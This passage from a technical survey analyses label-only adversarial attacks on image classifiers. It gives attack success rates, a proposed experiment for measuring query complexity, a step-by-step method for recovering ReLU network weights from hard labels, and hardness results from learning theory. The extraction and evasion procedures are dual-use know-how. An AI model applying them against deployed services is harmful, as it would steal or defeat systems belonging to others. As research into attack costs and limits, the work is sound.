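| GuidedRay, chosen label | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 5.3% | 30.4% |
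| GuidedRay, chosen label | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.2 | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| GuidedRay, chosen label | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 2.6% | 5.7% |

The last row is for a network trained on adversarial examples. DPAttack also did worse against such networks, succeeding on about half of ImageNet images within 1,000 queries. The geometry predicts this if adversarial training moves the boundary further from the images.

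Background knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet within 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4% when it had 30 photographs of the desired class instead of one. DPAttack changed the output of Google's commercial image-labelling service for every image tested, using an average of 19 queries and altering each image by at most 0.05.

### What the theorems guarantee

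Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that their attack converges to a stationary point if the attacker knows the true direction at every step. At a stationary point, the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle, but the point may not be the nearest one on the boundary. They also prove that the average estimate from random probes approaches the true direction as the probes move closer to the boundary point. Neither theorem gives the number of queries the whole attack needs.

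Liu and colleagues prove that flipping runs finds the correct signs with fewer queries than flipping fixed blocks, assuming the correct signs come in coherent blocks. Their measurements cast doubt on this assumption. In convolutional networks, the correct sign changed at almost every pixel among the 2% of pixel values that matter most. A search that flips runs of several pixels can't reproduce such a pattern. DPAttack still succeeds, presumably because it needs only some of the signs to be right.

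*Contract And Conquer* (2026) bounds the number of rounds before an attack succeeds. In each round, the attacker trains a substitute network on the target's labels, attacks the substitute and tries the result on the target. The bound grows like the logarithm of γδ/m, where δ is the size of the region searched, γ limits how steeply the substitute's output can change, and m is the margin by which the substitute fits the labels seen so far. The bound assumes that γ and m hold in every round and that the attacker can always fool the substitute. These assumptions can't all hold if the target has no adversarial example in the region, so an attacker can't use the bound to know in advance whether it will succeed.

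### From success rates to query complexity

All these label-only attacks use their queries on one given image, while QC is the number of queries needed for a map that covers all images. A success rate of 97.5% within 1,000 queries per image therefore doesn't mean that QC is at most 1,000. The median number of queries can also mislead, because it usually includes only successful attempts. An attack that fails on difficult images can have a lower median than one that succeeds on them.

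QC could also be much lower than these budgets. Liu and colleagues found that they had to move images a median distance of 0.069 along their starting pattern before a ResNet-50 changed its label. The pattern depends only on the image, so without making any queries, an attacker could write down a map that moves every image this far and would fool the network on roughly half of them. Since the adversarial risk can't exceed 100%, the map would reach a share of about 1/2. If the same held for 99% of the networks that training might produce, QC at α = 1/2 would be zero for moves slightly larger than 0.069.

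The substitute-model attack by Papernot and colleagues is closer to the definition. It succeeded 79% of the time, so its success rate was at least 79% of what a white-box attacker could have achieved. But the attack was on a single network, so nothing about κ can be inferred from it.

An experiment to estimate QC could work like this:

1. Train several hundred networks with the same procedure, using a fresh training sample and fresh random bits for each, and keep them hidden.
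2. Tell the attacker the procedure and let it train as many networks of its own as it likes.
3. Allow it q label queries to one hidden network. It must then output a program that changes any image by at most ε.
4. Run the program on new images without further queries, and count the errors it causes.
5. Divide this number by the errors that the best white-box attack causes on the same network and images. The attack succeeds if the ratio is at least α.
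6. Repeat this for all the hidden networks, starting with q = 0, and find the smallest q at which the attacker succeeds on at least 99% of them.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, the attacker would have to succeed on 299 networks in a row. The experiment could only give an upper estimate of QC, because a better attacker might need fewer queries. The white-box attack may also miss some adversarial examples, which would make the ratio in step 5 too high.

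### Recovering the network from its labels

An attacker that recovers a network's weights can attack it as in the white-box setting. The number of queries needed for recovery is therefore an upper bound on QC, even at α = 1, if recovery works for enough of the networks that training might produce. The bound may be very loose, since evading a classifier often doesn't require reconstructing it.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, describe a recovery method for ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or outputs zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the network is linear and its decision boundary is flat. The boundary bends only where a neuron switches, so its bends reveal the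 neurons:

1. Find a point on the boundary by repeated halving, and follow the flat piece until it bends.
2. Measure the direction of the boundary on both sides of the bend, with one binary search per input coordinate.
3. Calculate where the two flat pieces meet. This intersection lies in the plane on which some neuron switches, but has one dimension too few to determine it.
4. Find a second bend caused by the same neuron. Together, the two intersections determine the plane, and therefore the neuron's weights up to a common factor.
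5. Determine on which side the neuron is active. Flat pieces tend to be shorter on the active side, because the neuron's changing output makes later neurons switch sooner. Comparing many bends gives a reliable answer.
6. Once all the neurons in a layer are known, calculate their effect and repeat the procedure for the next layer.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only labels can recover the parameters of typical networks with polynomially many queries and in polynomial time. They tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. The best earlier label-only method would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps.

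They assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can query the network on any real-valued input with high precision. A service that accepts only 256 brightness levels per pixel doesn't meet the second condition, and following a boundary would be much harder with such coarsely spaced inputs.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that the method can also stall on a single neuron that is almost always active, because the attacker rarely sees that neuron switch. Observing a switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, so the method doesn't always run in polynomial time.

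### What recovery costs in practice

The CIFAR-10 result was a proof of concept that relied on access to the network's internals. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the experiments on trained networks calculated boundary directions from the real weights and read the neurons' states directly to determine the active side.

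The experiments also left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the original method would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for 100,000 bends in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. The paper's faster comparison recovered the layer's weights, up to sign and scale, in 6.4 hours.

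They still used inside knowledge to find the bends in that network. They report about 7 million queries, or roughly 70 per bend. With labels alone, measuring one boundary direction takes 3,071 binary searches. At 20 queries per search, measuring two directions for each of 100,000 bends would take about 12 billion queries.

On a smaller network, Chen, Tang and colleagues used only labels throughout. It had 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, or about 17,000 parameters:

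| Part recovered, up to sign and scale | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 21 million | 0.05 |
| Second hidden layer | 1.8 billion | 4.2 |
| 26 of 64 neurons in the third | 4.9 billion | 6.6 |

Ito and colleagues then recovered whole trained networks from labels alone, which they say had not been done before for trained deep networks of this kind. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each and classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They find a neuron's active side by reusing about 50 bends the attack has already collected, so this step usually needs no new queries.

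The recovered networks gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random Gaussian inputs. This may not be enough for a white-box attack, because an error region like the 1% cap could lie entirely within the remaining 2%. Gaussian inputs also don't resemble digits or clothes, and an attacker needs a copy that is accurate close to real images, where the adversarial examples are.

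### The proved case of one hidden layer

In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) prove that their algorithm can learn every ReLU network with one hidden layer, not just typical ones. Its query count and running time are polynomial in the number of inputs and neurons, the size of the weights and the accuracy required. But each query returns the network's numerical output, so the theorem doesn't directly bound QC for label-only access.

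It also promises only a small average squared error on Gaussian inputs. Recovering the exact weights of an arbitrary network is impossible with any fixed number of queries, because three neurons can combine into a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow bump, and finding a bump of width w takes on the order of 1/w queries. Missing the bump hardly changes the average error, but it could matter a great deal to an attacker if many inputs lie within reach of the bump.

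### Few queries can still require enormous computation

An attacker with unlimited computing power can learn from surprisingly few labels. Suppose it knows that the classifier is one of the 2^10,000 formulas that can be written with 10,000 bits. If it sees the labels of about 700,000 random inputs, a standard bound guarantees with 99% confidence that every formula matching all those labels is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. The attacker needs to find just one such formula, but trying all of them would take far longer than the age of the universe.

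Choosing the queries doesn't always make the search manageable. Angluin and Kharitonov proved in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991) that no polynomial-time learner can predict the labels of arbitrary Boolean formulas, even if it can query any input. The same holds for threshold circuits of constant depth, which are neural networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Both results assume that certain problems, such as factoring large numbers of a particular kind, are hard.

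The classifier in the proof has a decryption procedure hidden inside it, so its label for an encrypted message is the bit that was encrypted. Each query therefore decrypts a message of the learner's choice. Some encryption schemes remain secure even against an attacker who can do this, so the learner can't predict the label of a new encrypted message.

Angluin and Kharitonov also used digital signatures to show that queries can be useless. Suppose a formula can return 1 only on inputs with a valid signature. A polynomial-time learner can't forge signatures, so its queries return 0 unless it repeats an example it has already received. Angluin and Kharitonov proved that, if suitable one-way functions exist, CNF and DNF formulas are either predictable in polynomial time without queries or not predictable in polynomial time even with them.

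These results are consistent with the recovery of trained ReLU networks by Carlini and colleagues. Their method relies on properties of typical networks, and they acknowledge that someone could build a network to resist it. If a network contains a decryption procedure, an attacker might need only a few queries to determine the classifier and still be unable to compute an attack from the answers.
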